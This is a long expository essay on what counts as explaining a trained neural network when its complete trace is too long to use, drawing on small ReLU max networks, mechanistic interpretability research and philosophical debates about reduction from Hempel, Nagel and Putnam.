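# What counts as explaining a neural network when its complete low-level description is too complex to use

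## What is fully known about a trained network and what is still asked

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Such networks write the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, recognise objects in photographs and play Go better than any person. Anyone with a copy of a network has a complete record of its contents and can repeat every calculation it performs. Yet the engineers who build large networks can rarely say why a given input leads to a given output. This raises a question, for philosophers of science as much as for engineers, about what would count as an explanation when the full account is far too long for anyone to use.

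### Weights, activations and the length of a trace

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) writes it as max(t, 0). The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Once the network is trained, its weights stay the same for every input, while its activations change with the input.

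A language model is a network that takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most modern language models are transformers, in which every token has a list of numbers and each layer adds its results to those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formulas in about two pages.

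People write the program that trains a network, and that program sets the weights by a method called gradient descent. It starts with random weights. For each of a vast number of examples, it runs the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.

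The low-level description of a network consists of its architecture (which unit feeds which), all its weights, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Anyone who has this description and an input can write out the trace, which is a record of every arithmetic step the network performs on that input.

How long would a trace be? *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on a network for earth observation, gives the count for one layer. If each of d inputs feeds each of k units, the layer has n = d × k weights. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer costs 2n steps per token. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the same rule to a whole language model, with 100 billion weights in use for each token as the example:

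2 × 100,000,000,000 = 200,000,000,000 steps per token.

A clerk who did one step per second, day and night, would need about 6,300 years for one token. Cankaya also cites usage data in which the average request has a 5,400-token prompt and a 600-token answer. The trace for a request of that size has 1.2 million billion steps. This is an undercount, because the rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The omitted part grows with the length of the text.

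The low-level description settles a chatbot's output, provided it records the details that can make the same question get two different answers. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program draws the next token at random, according to the probabilities. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the draw repeatable, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed with each request. The rest comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and the order can depend on how many requests a server handles at once. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to this changing load. Cankaya found that the network's results repeat bit for bit when the record includes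 the type of chip, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The exception was a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

### Two networks that return the larger of two numbers

A network small enough to read in full makes the rest easier to discuss. Write r for the rectifier. Network A takes two numbers, a and b. It has three hidden units, with activations r(a−b), r(b) and r(−b), and its output is

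r(a−b) + r(b) − r(−b).

The network's low-level description consists of nine weights. The weights from the inputs a and b are 1 and −1 for the unit r(a−b), 0 and 1 for r(b), and 0 and −1 for r(−b). The weights from these units to the output are 1, 1 and −1. At two steps per weight, a trace has eighteen multiplications and additions, plus three uses of r. For the input (7, 2), the units compute r(5) = 5, r(2) = 2 and r(−2) = 0, so the output is 5 + 2 − 0 = 7. For (3, 5), they compute r(−2) = 0, r(5) = 5 and r(−5) = 0, so the output is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5.

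The network returned the larger number both times, and it always will. The proof uses two identities that Myrisiotis states. The first, r(b) − r(−b) = b, holds for every b, including negative values. The second is max(a, b) = b + r(a−b). Network A therefore starts from b and adds any amount by which a exceeds b. If a is larger, the sum is b + (a−b) = a. Otherwise, it adds nothing and the result is b.

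Network B has the hidden units r(b−a), r(a) and r(−a), and the output r(b−a) + r(a) − r(−a). This output equals a plus the amount, if any, by which b exceeds a.

| Input (a, b) | A: r(a−b), r(b), r(−b) | Output of A | B: r(b−a), r(a), r(−a) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 5, 2, 0 | 7 | 0, 7, 0 | 7 |
| (3, 5) | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 |
| (−4, −9) | 5, 0, 9 | −4 | 0, 0, 4 | −4 |

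Networks A and B give the same output for every pair of numbers, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Their activations differ, and so do the effects of damaging them. If r(a−b) is held at zero in network A, the network returns b whatever a is, so on (7, 2) it now gives 2. If r(b−a) is held at zero in network B, the network still gives 7 on (7, 2).

The same gap has practical consequences in large models. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may behave identically even though one uses methods that carry over to new situations and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Researchers therefore ask how faithful an account is, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an account that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate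 steps also match. For example, "It starts from a and adds the excess of b" correctly predicts all of network A's outputs but misdescribes how the network computes them.

### Describing, simulating, predicting, explaining, understanding

Arguments about whether anyone "knows how a network works" tend to slide between five different achievements. Network A keeps them apart.

A list of network A's units and its nine weights is a complete and correct description, but a person could copy it out without noticing that the network picks the larger number.

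Simulating A means carrying out the steps and arriving at the same result, which a machine or a schoolchild with a pencil can do. The most thorough case on record for a language model is probably Cankaya's. To let outside inspectors check what an AI company has computed, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates on an ordinary processor every rounding decision of the graphics chips that normally run such models. In tests on the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, the program exactly reproduced some 71 million intermediate numbers for a text of 4,000 tokens. Even this exact simulation does not explain why the model prefers one word to another. Cankaya never claimed that it did, since checking a computation does not require explaining it.

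It is possible to predict a network's outputs without examining its weights. Someone who has watched A handle a hundred pairs will guess the rule and predict the next output correctly, for B as well as for A. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a more surprising case from 2024. McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training task alone that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought not to matter. They had GPT-4 count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well count better.

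An explanation answers a "why" question. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, it closes the gap between what people already know and what they observe by giving a reason to have expected the observation. For example, Network A returned 7 because it took b, which was 2, and added 5, the amount by which a exceeded b. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. People who know the mechanism also know where to intervene, which they can't learn from a list of regularities. In the damage test above, only someone who knows what r(a−b) contributes can predict the effect of removing it.

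Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following several philosophers, say that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. An account is intelligible if a person with suitable training can grasp and use it. It is disputed whether an account that no human could ever grasp would still count as an explanation.

Even for a small network, having the complete description is different from knowing why it works. Myrisiotis studied networks that return the largest of several numbers with only two hidden layers. Other researchers had already built such networks for up to twelve inputs, but beyond five inputs the known proofs relied on computer searches and calculations. For six inputs, Myrisiotis gives a network with 17 units in one hidden layer and 41 in the other. A computer search found the formula behind this network too, but the separate proof places the six inputs on the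 corners of a hexagon and shows, case by case, how 39 terms cancel until only the largest input is left. A reader who had only the weights could run this network without knowing why it works, although it has just 58 hidden units and a simple task.

### Marr's levels and the search for mechanisms

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any system that processes information can be analyzed at three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how a physical system carries out the procedure. Ku and colleagues recount one of Marr's examples, a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in, which corresponds to a law of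 arithmetic. We can state that law without knowing whether the register is mechanical or electronic.

The levels are easy to tell apart in the two small networks. A and B have the same task, returning the larger number. Their algorithms differ because A starts from b and B starts from a. The implementation consists of the nine weights and whatever carries out the sums, such as a chip or a person with a pencil. It can change, even in its weights, while the algorithm stays the same. For example, doubling the weights that lead into r(a−b) in network A and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output unchanged, because r(2a−2b)/2 equals r(a−b).

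Large networks are harder to divide into levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the weights, the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the implementation level, and want explanations at the two levels above it. Ku and colleagues also put artificial neurons and the small assemblies they form at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's arrangement fits A and B better, because looking at the hidden units shows which of two algorithms is running, and that is more than a fact about hardware.

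Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Barez and colleagues count work as part of the field only if researchers examine the inside of the model and support causal claims by intervening, for instance by switching a part off and observing what changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation should concern the network itself rather than the chat program built around it, refer to things that are really there, and be open to refutation.

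The parts these accounts mention are usually features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and uses. In network A, "how far a exceeds b" is a feature, represented by the activation r(a−b). Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use the word both for the property and for the internal thing that represents it, which philosophers of mind have long kept apart. Barez and colleagues use it in the second sense, for a structure in the space of activations that helps to predict whether a concept is present and has a causal effect on its expression. Such a structure need not be a single unit. In large models, one unit often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many units. Barez and colleagues also allow that some concepts a network represents may have no natural description in human terms,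 which affects whether an account of them could be intelligible.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out one task. In network A, the units r(b) and r(−b) and their connections to the output form a circuit that passes b to the output with its sign intact. Using this circuit and the feature "how far a exceeds b", we can give the mechanistic account of A in one sentence.

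No short explanation exists for a large model as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that researchers had all the weights and could inspect any part of the computation, but that nobody they knew felt they understood how such networks work. The field has grown a great deal since, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still finds the field's methods far from an understanding of everything these models do. Secrecy is part of the difficulty, since, as Ku and colleagues note, companies keep the weights of many leading models private. But the companies that have the weights face the same puzzle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the situation to that of a physicist who knew every particle and force in the universe and could move each atom at will. The lowest level of a trained network is completely known in this way, and the remaining question is what more is needed to understand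 it.

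## The argument from the guaranteed existence of a low-level description

One tempting answer is that, in principle, nobody needs anything more. Every output of a network follows from its weights and its input by ordinary arithmetic, so an explanation of every output must exist, even if nobody has the time to read it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic fix every activation and every output of a network.
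2. So a complete derivation of every output exists, namely the trace.
3. A derivation of what a system does from its parts and their interactions explains what the system does.
4. So every output of every network has a mechanistic explanation.

The first two steps together guarantee that a complete low-level derivation of any output exists, whether or not anyone can use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if f is the network and f(x) = y, then the trace of f on the input x is a formal proof that f(x) = y. They call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It is always available, but they think it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

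### Four conclusions of rising strength

The most modest conclusion from the guarantee is that only the weights, the input and the arithmetic contribute to the output. This follows from the first premise alone.

A derivation of a network's output also exists. The network produces the output in a finite number of steps, and a computer can record each of them, so anyone with enough storage can write the derivation down.

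The conclusion that an explanation exists also depends on the premise that deriving a behavior from parts and their interactions explains that behavior. This premise is about explanation in general, so facts about networks or arithmetic cannot establish it. In support of it, many philosophers of science hold that we explain why something happens by explaining how it happens, and a trace shows how in finer detail than biologists can get. A trace even seems to meet the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for mechanistic explanations and restate in their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). It lists numbers that occur in the network, rerunning the network could show it to be wrong, and it follows the causal chain from input to output without a gap. Other philosophers reject the premise, including Hilary Putnam, who used the example of a square peg that will not go into a round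 hole.

The boldest conclusion is that a particular published account explains the network, such as the claim that a certain circuit carries out a certain task. The guarantee does not support this conclusion, because a complete low-level description exists whether or not the account is correct. For example, every output of network A has a complete derivation, but the claim that A "starts from a and adds the excess of b" is still false. To support a published account, researchers need evidence about that account, such as a match between its intermediate steps and the network's.

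### A network of random weights and a lookup table

A good way to test the argument is to apply it to systems with little or nothing in them to understand. Take the layout of network A, with its two inputs and three hidden units, and replace the nine weights with numbers picked at random:

0.5 × r(0.3a − 1.2b) − 1.4 × r(−0.7a + 0.4b) + 0.2 × r(1.1a + 0.9b).

For the input (7, 2), the hidden units compute r(−0.3) = 0, r(−4.1) = 0 and r(9.5) = 9.5, so the output is 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9. The trace has as many steps as network A's because the two networks have the same layout. It proves that the output is 1.9 as rigorously as A's trace proves that A returns 7. But this network has no task, and no rule about a and b summarizes its behavior better than the formula.

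With nine weights that hardly matters, because anyone can take in the formula at a glance. A network with 100 billion random weights would produce gibberish, but tracing each token would still take 200 billion steps, the same as in a trained network of that size. Mathematicians can describe some properties of random networks as a class, such as how widely their outputs vary. But to explain why this particular network produced one token rather than another, they would have to go through the arithmetic.

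A lookup table fails to explain for a different reason. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, one for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each row gives the larger number. We derive the output for (7, 2) by finding its row and reading off the 7. This derivation is complete, short and easy to follow, but it gives no reason to expect 7. If somebody changed the output in that row to 31, the derivation of 31 would be just as good, and the other 9,999 rows would stay the same. Any reason why the row contains 7 comes from the person who filled in the table.

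Real networks can come close to this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise to new cases. Even ordinary models may have memorised some answers, or may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. A large model could therefore work like a lookup table for some behaviours and follow a general method for others. A complete low-level description is guaranteed to exist in both cases, so we cannot use that guarantee to tell them apart.

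A complete low-level description is guaranteed to exist for Network A, the random network and the table, so this guarantee cannot distinguish a good account from a bad one.

A defender could still insist that the trace explains the random network's 1.9, since there is nothing else to know about how the 1.9 arose. That position is consistent, but it implies that every computer program, working or broken, has an explanation for each thing it does, so the existence of one for a chatbot's answers is unremarkable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi in effect accept this when they call the trace an explanation but deny that it is usually a good one. This leaves open what makes an explanation good.

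### What the guarantee gives researchers

The guarantee is still very useful in practice. In most sciences, instruments limit what researchers can observe. People who study a network can read every activation exactly, repeat any run exactly if they have recorded the hardware and software details that Cankaya lists, and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, change any number at any point as precisely as they like. They can therefore run the same case twice with a single difference, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. In the damage test on network A, the two runs differed only in the change to r(a−b), so that change must account for the whole drop in the output from 7 to 2.

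Researchers can also check the intermediate steps of their accounts against the low-level record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account that passes this check "explanatorily faithful". For network A with the input (3, 5), the account "start from b and add any excess of a" gives the intermediate values 5 and 0. These match values computed from the hidden units, since r(b) − r(−b) is 5 and r(a−b) is 0. The rival account, "start from a and add any excess of b", gives 3 and 2, neither of which appears among the trace's hidden activations of 0, 5 and 0.

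The guarantee doesn't settle how closely an account has to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what they want to do. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe may need a much more precise one.

Finally, the guarantee rules out influences missing from the low-level description. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a network's properties "supervene" on the low-level facts, meaning the properties cannot differ unless some low-level fact differs too. If an account of a circuit makes a wrong prediction, whatever it missed is in the weights and activations, though researchers may not find it.

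The guarantee that a low-level description exists covers only the network itself, but most people use products that combine a network with other software, such as search tools or other networks. Fully deriving what such a product did would also require the contents of every web page and tool result it took in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that explanations of the network alone will often be insufficient for these larger systems.

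### Yarkoni and the Toyota Corolla

In *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, a talk at a 2016 workshop on artificial and biological networks, Yarkoni attacked what he called the "mysterian" view that we still understand very little about what networks learn. He found this view surprising because the people who express it demonstrably understand an enormous amount about the systems they study, and troubling because, if it is true, there is little reason to hope that anyone will understand these systems later. He suggested that researchers would make more progress by largely sidestepping the question of what information a network contains and studying its architecture and algorithms instead.

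Yarkoni is right that researchers know a lot. They know the architecture and the training procedure, and that knowledge is sometimes enough to anticipate odd behaviour, as when McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's counting errors from its training task. The remark about optimism is a weaker argument, since a claim can be both discouraging and true. His advice also partly concedes the "mysterians'" point, because he proposes to work around what a network has learned, which is what they say they don't understand.

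A related worry in neuroscience is that researchers who model the brain with neural networks are merely replacing one black box with another. Crook and Kästner call this worry unfounded in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They grant that the networks are difficult to understand, but deny that better prediction requires giving up understanding.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the internet forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq wrote that he did not understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable in the car would be of little use to the scholar, who first needs the idea of a combustion engine. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent idea for language models. His test was whether he could himself sketch a program that could talk, without relying on a training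 process to fill in the numbers.

A member of the team behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper led by Jason Gross that measures explanations by the length of proofs, replied that Bushnaq had the wrong complete description in mind. The right one is the trace of the network on every piece of its training text, rather than a list of its weights. If the scholar already knew that a spark can jump between two metal plates and that petrol ignites and expands, the team member argued, a frame-by-frame description of the moving car would eventually convince the scholar that such motion is possible. The only remaining task would be to hold the whole description in mind at once. For a network, the team member continued, we already have the building blocks, which are floating-point operations, a computer's arithmetic on rounded numbers.

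The trace is too long for one person to hold in mind. For a network with 100 billion weights and a training text of two trillion tokens, it has about 4 × 10²³ steps, not counting the omitted part of attention. At one step per second, the clerk would need nearly 13 million billion years to complete it.

The comparison with the car is also weak because "petrol ignites and expands" already conveys much of the idea of a combustion engine, while "numbers multiply and add" conveys nothing about how a machine could talk, since the same operations also run the random network and the payroll.

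Convincing the scholar that a car can move is also different from helping the scholar understand how it moves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. Nothing is hidden in a trace, but a reader who has checked every line may still be convinced of the result without understanding why it holds.

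The *Compact Proofs* team does not treat the trace as understanding. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross described the baseline as running a model on every input and writing down every operation, with "no understanding in the proof". In his view, understanding shows up when researchers can prove something comparable in far fewer steps. The reply to Bushnaq also connects understanding with compressing the trace. The two sides are therefore closer than the exchange suggests, since neither thinks a person should want to read the full record. They differ over whether shortening it is the right way to find the engine.

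Another commenter in Bushnaq's thread doubted that there is an engine to find, guessing that a short program sketch of roughly the kind Bushnaq wanted exists but would disappoint him, and that a truly illuminating account, if there is one, might be tremendously complex. Someone else suspected that every transformer is mostly a vast pile of rules of thumb. A complete low-level description exists whether or not these commenters are right, so its guaranteed existence can't settle the question.

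### The Explanatory View Hypothesis

If the premise that derivations explain also covers random networks and lookup tables, one way to repair the argument is to specify what a network must contain for there to be anything worth extracting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attempt this with their Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that interpretability research is a principled way to understand networks because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

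Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the question that interpretability researchers want to answer, which is how a network handles inputs it never saw in training. To do so, the network has to exploit regularities in the training data, which come from regularities in the world. As it learns to generalise, corresponding structure forms inside it. A system has structure if its behaviour is compressible, meaning that the process that generates the behaviour takes fewer bits to write down than the observations of it. For an idealised pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless list of measured positions. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structures the "ur-explanation", and the researcher's job is to uncover it.

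To argue that such structures correspond to something real, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. It holds that the success of our best theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle unless those theories were at least roughly true. They argue that a network that keeps predicting new cases correctly therefore probably represents real features of the world. By the same reasoning, a researcher's account that keeps predicting the activations in every layer, and still holds under interventions on the network, probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

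The hypothesis improves on the bare guarantee because it applies only to networks that generalise. It does not guarantee an explanation of a network with random weights or a table of memorised answers, since neither generalises. It also gives researchers a reason to expect that they will find an explanation when they study a network that does. The best example Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer is a small one from 2023, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face). Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that account faithful layer by layer, and say that some others are less faithful.

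The no-miracles argument faces a long-standing objection from the philosophy of science, that a false theory can predict well. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries using circles upon circles that do not exist. Similarly, an account of network B predicts every output of network A but is wrong about A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can answer that they require success in every layer and under intervention, which is a much harder test than predicting outputs. This answer seems good for small networks. For large ones, whether it works depends on how many activations an account actually predicts, which has to be measured.

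### Whether compressible means intelligible

According to the hypothesis, a network that generalises has structure, a network with structure can be compressed, and a network that can be compressed has explanations that people can understand. The last step is the weakest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that explanations are compressions that help people to understand. That is surely right, but it makes intelligibility part of the definition of an explanation, so it cannot show that a compressible network is intelligible.

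Compressibility is also easy to achieve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A network with 100 billion weights determines the output for all of them, so it is an enormous compression of its own behaviour, yet people still find it baffling. The same is true of a network with random weights. Even a random network therefore has structure by the definition given above, and only its failure to generalise excludes it.

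A random network's description can be much shorter still. Programmers usually generate "random" weights from a single seed number, so a few lines of code and the seed can reproduce all 100 billion weights exactly. Hardly any description could be shorter, but it doesn't explain why the network assigns one token a higher probability than another.

The choice of variables matters too. Bushnaq imagines a language model that has a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", and fifty features for attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular setting of the fifty attributes. Some circuits look up facts about particular animals. Others use an attribute such as size, which also applies to houses and economies. If researchers describe the activations in terms of animals, the circuits for animal facts look simple, but a circuit that uses size has a thousand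 small connections. If they describe the activations in terms of attributes, the circuit for size looks simple, but looking up a fact about cats involves fifty connections. Both descriptions are exact and hold the same information. Even with a complete description, researchers still have to find out which variables each circuit uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further assumption to infer intelligibility from compressibility. This assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is roughly that people can understand whatever matters in how such a network behaves. They present it as a conjecture and do not argue for it.

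## When a derivation from the parts explains: reduction in the philosophy of science

The argument from the guarantee depends on the premise that deriving what a system does from its parts explains what it does. Philosophers debated this premise decades before anyone trained a large network, mostly under the name of reduction, which means deriving the facts or laws of one level from those of a lower level. Their examples were thermometers, flagpoles and wooden pegs, but networks A and B raise many of the same difficulties.

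### Explaining by deriving from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) is the classic defence of the premise. Their first example is a mercury thermometer dipped into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then climbs quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands and leaves more room inside. It climbs because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This account combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Hempel and Oppenheim count it as an explanation because these facts and laws together entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

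Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements. Those statements must include general laws, and the derivation must depend on those laws. The explaining statements must also be testable, and they must be true. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. An account is therefore incomplete if it could not have been used to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete because it gives neither the laws nor enough of the circumstances to show that the car had to overturn.

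A trace easily meets these conditions. Arithmetic is not an empirical law, but explaining why a particular machine printed 7 also requires the general statement that its chip multiplies and adds correctly, which anyone can test. But the random network and the lookup table meet the conditions just as easily.

Sylvain Bromberger supplied the best-known counterexample, which *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* recounts. Suppose the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole is 10 metres high. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But the same law also lets us start from a shadow of 17.3 metres and derive a pole of 10 metres. The second argument is as valid as the first, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

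The flagpole problem also arises for network A. Suppose we know its weights, that b was 2, and that the output was 7. Since r(2) − r(−2) is 2, the unit r(a−2) must have contributed 5, so a was 7. This derivation has no gaps, but the output does not explain the input, which was 7 because somebody typed 7.

The usual diagnosis is that an explanation must run from causes to effects, which a valid argument need not do. The trace meets this requirement because its steps follow the order in which the machine computes. But the premise is wrong as stated, because being a derivation is not enough to make something an explanation. If the trace explains the output, it does so because it follows the causes.

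### Temperature and moving molecules

Explaining a law is harder than explaining an event. Hempel and Oppenheim held that we explain a law by deducing it from a wider one, but *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* notes that they never tried to say how this works. One obstacle is that a law can be deduced from a wider statement that doesn't explain it. For example, the statement "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law both hold" is wider than Kepler's laws and entails them, but it doesn't explain why planets move in ellipses.

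Ernest Nagel worked out the most influential account of how one theory explains another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, a theory reduces to a second theory on Nagel's model when its laws follow logically from the second theory, with the help of bridge laws if the two theories have different vocabularies. The standard example is the behaviour of gases. The higher-level law is

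pV = NkT,

where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The lower-level theory is mechanics, and it deals only with the masses and movements of the molecules.

The derivation starts with a cubic box whose sides have length L. A molecule of mass m flies towards one wall at speed v, bounces off, crosses the box and returns after 2L/v seconds. Each bounce reverses its momentum from mv to −mv, so the wall receives 2mv. Dividing by the time between bounces gives an average force of mv²/L. To get the pressure, we add up this force for all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall. Since the molecules have no preferred direction, only a third of their energy of motion belongs to movement towards or away from that wall. The result is

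pV = (2/3) × N × E,

where E is the average energy of motion of a molecule.

This looks like the gas law, but it does not contain temperature, and more mechanics will not introduce it. The derivation needs the bridge law E = (3/2)kT. Substituting this for E turns the mechanical result into pV = NkT. Nagel allowed that a bridge law might state a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. This one states an empirical fact that physicists had to discover.

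Some philosophers doubt that even the textbook case of reduction works. Needham defends part of Nagel's account but argues that the temperature of a gas does not reduce to the average energy of its molecules once we write every condition the derivation needs into the lower-level theory. One reason for doubt is that molecules all flying in the same direction at the same speed have an average energy of motion, but that energy does not give the gas a temperature. The bridge law holds only for a gas in thermal equilibrium.

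Nagel also added informal conditions. The bridge laws must be well established, and the lower-level theory should suggest improvements to the higher-level one. He needed conditions like these because, if logical derivation were enough, every theory would reduce to itself and to any self-contradictory theory.

Bridge laws matter for networks because a trace contains none. The trace of network A on (7, 2) contains the number 5, and the claim that this 5 is "how far a exceeds b" connects the vocabulary of weights and activations to the vocabulary of larger and smaller. In network A, this connection follows from the definition of the rectifier. In a large model, the claim that some pattern of activations represents the size of an animal is an empirical hypothesis. The guarantee supplies only the arithmetic, so researchers still have to find and test such hypotheses.

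Another difficulty for Nagel's model is that the law to be derived may be false, and a true theory cannot entail a false law. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of Galileo's law of free fall, which they say follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. But Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration. According to Newton, gravity grows stronger as the body gets closer to the centre of the earth, so the acceleration rises by about 0.003% over a fall of 100 metres. Newton's theory therefore entails only a corrected version of Galileo's law, in which the acceleration is nearly constant.

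In Kenneth Schaffner's version of Nagel's model of reduction, we derive a corrected form of the higher-level theory from the lower-level one, and the corrected form must closely resemble the original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics who accuse Nagel of leaving no room for correction misrepresent him, since he also allowed for approximation.

Accounts of trained networks will nearly always need this amendment, because training seldom produces whole numbers. Suppose training had given network A an outgoing weight of 0.98 instead of 1 for the unit r(a−b). For (7, 2), the network would return 0.98 × 5 + 2 = 6.9. The statement "it returns the larger number" would then be strictly false, and the weights would instead imply "it returns b plus 98% of any excess of a over b". The two statements are close enough for most purposes on (7, 2). But for (1007, 7) the network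 would return 987, and whether an error of 20 counts as a close resemblance depends on what the user needs the number for.

### Putnam's square peg

Putnam (1973), in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, attacked the premise with a much simpler object, a board with a square hole 1 inch on a side and a round hole 1 inch across. A cubical wooden peg is slightly less than an inch on a side. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gives its size as 15/16 of an inch. The question is why the peg goes through the square hole and not through the round one.

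The ordinary answer is that the peg and the board are rigid, and a peg 15/16 inch square fits through a 1-inch square hole. It does not fit through a round hole 1 inch in diameter, because it measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

Another, much longer answer starts from a description of the peg and the board as well over 10²³ atoms, with all their positions and the forces between them. From this description and the laws of physics, one could in principle calculate what happens on every path the peg might take. The calculation would show that the peg gets through the square hole on some paths and through the round hole on none. This deduces the fact in question without leaving anything out.

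Putnam accepts that the deduction is possible but denies that it explains the fact. An explanation, he argues, must bring out the relevant features of a situation, and the particle description obscures them with irrelevant ones. The structure of the wood explains why the peg is rigid, and its rigidity, with some geometry, explains why it will not go through the round hole. In his view it does not follow that the structure of the wood explains why the peg will not go through, because explanation is not transitive. Nagel's model assumes the opposite, that if a lower-level theory explains higher-level laws, and those laws explain certain events, the lower-level theory explains the events too.

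In a 1975 version that Sober quotes, Putnam says he does not mind whether people call the particle story no explanation or just a "terrible" one, but he insists that preferring the geometrical explanation is not a matter of taste. A better explanation is more general and still holds when its assumptions change slightly. If we moved a few atoms or made the peg of steel, the geometrical explanation would stay the same, but we would have to redo the particle calculation. Because scientists look for laws, Putnam thinks an explanation that brings out the relevant law is better by science's own standards.

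### Explaining too much and not explaining at all

Lugg replied in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974) that Putnam himself sometimes speaks of "revealing" explanations. Someone who believes that deduction guarantees explanation can therefore say that the particle account explains but is not revealing, and that only revealing explanation fails to be transitive. Lugg thought a different objection was stronger. Reduction requires that the higher-level facts be derivable, and Putnam grants that they are. If a reduction can succeed without explaining anything in Putnam's sense, the peg example is not evidence against reduction.

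This second reply saves reduction, but only by giving up the premise. A reductionist who accepts it has a derivation of everything but no longer claims that the derivation explains anything. The argument from the guarantee has to get from a trace to an explanation, so only Lugg's first reply can help it.

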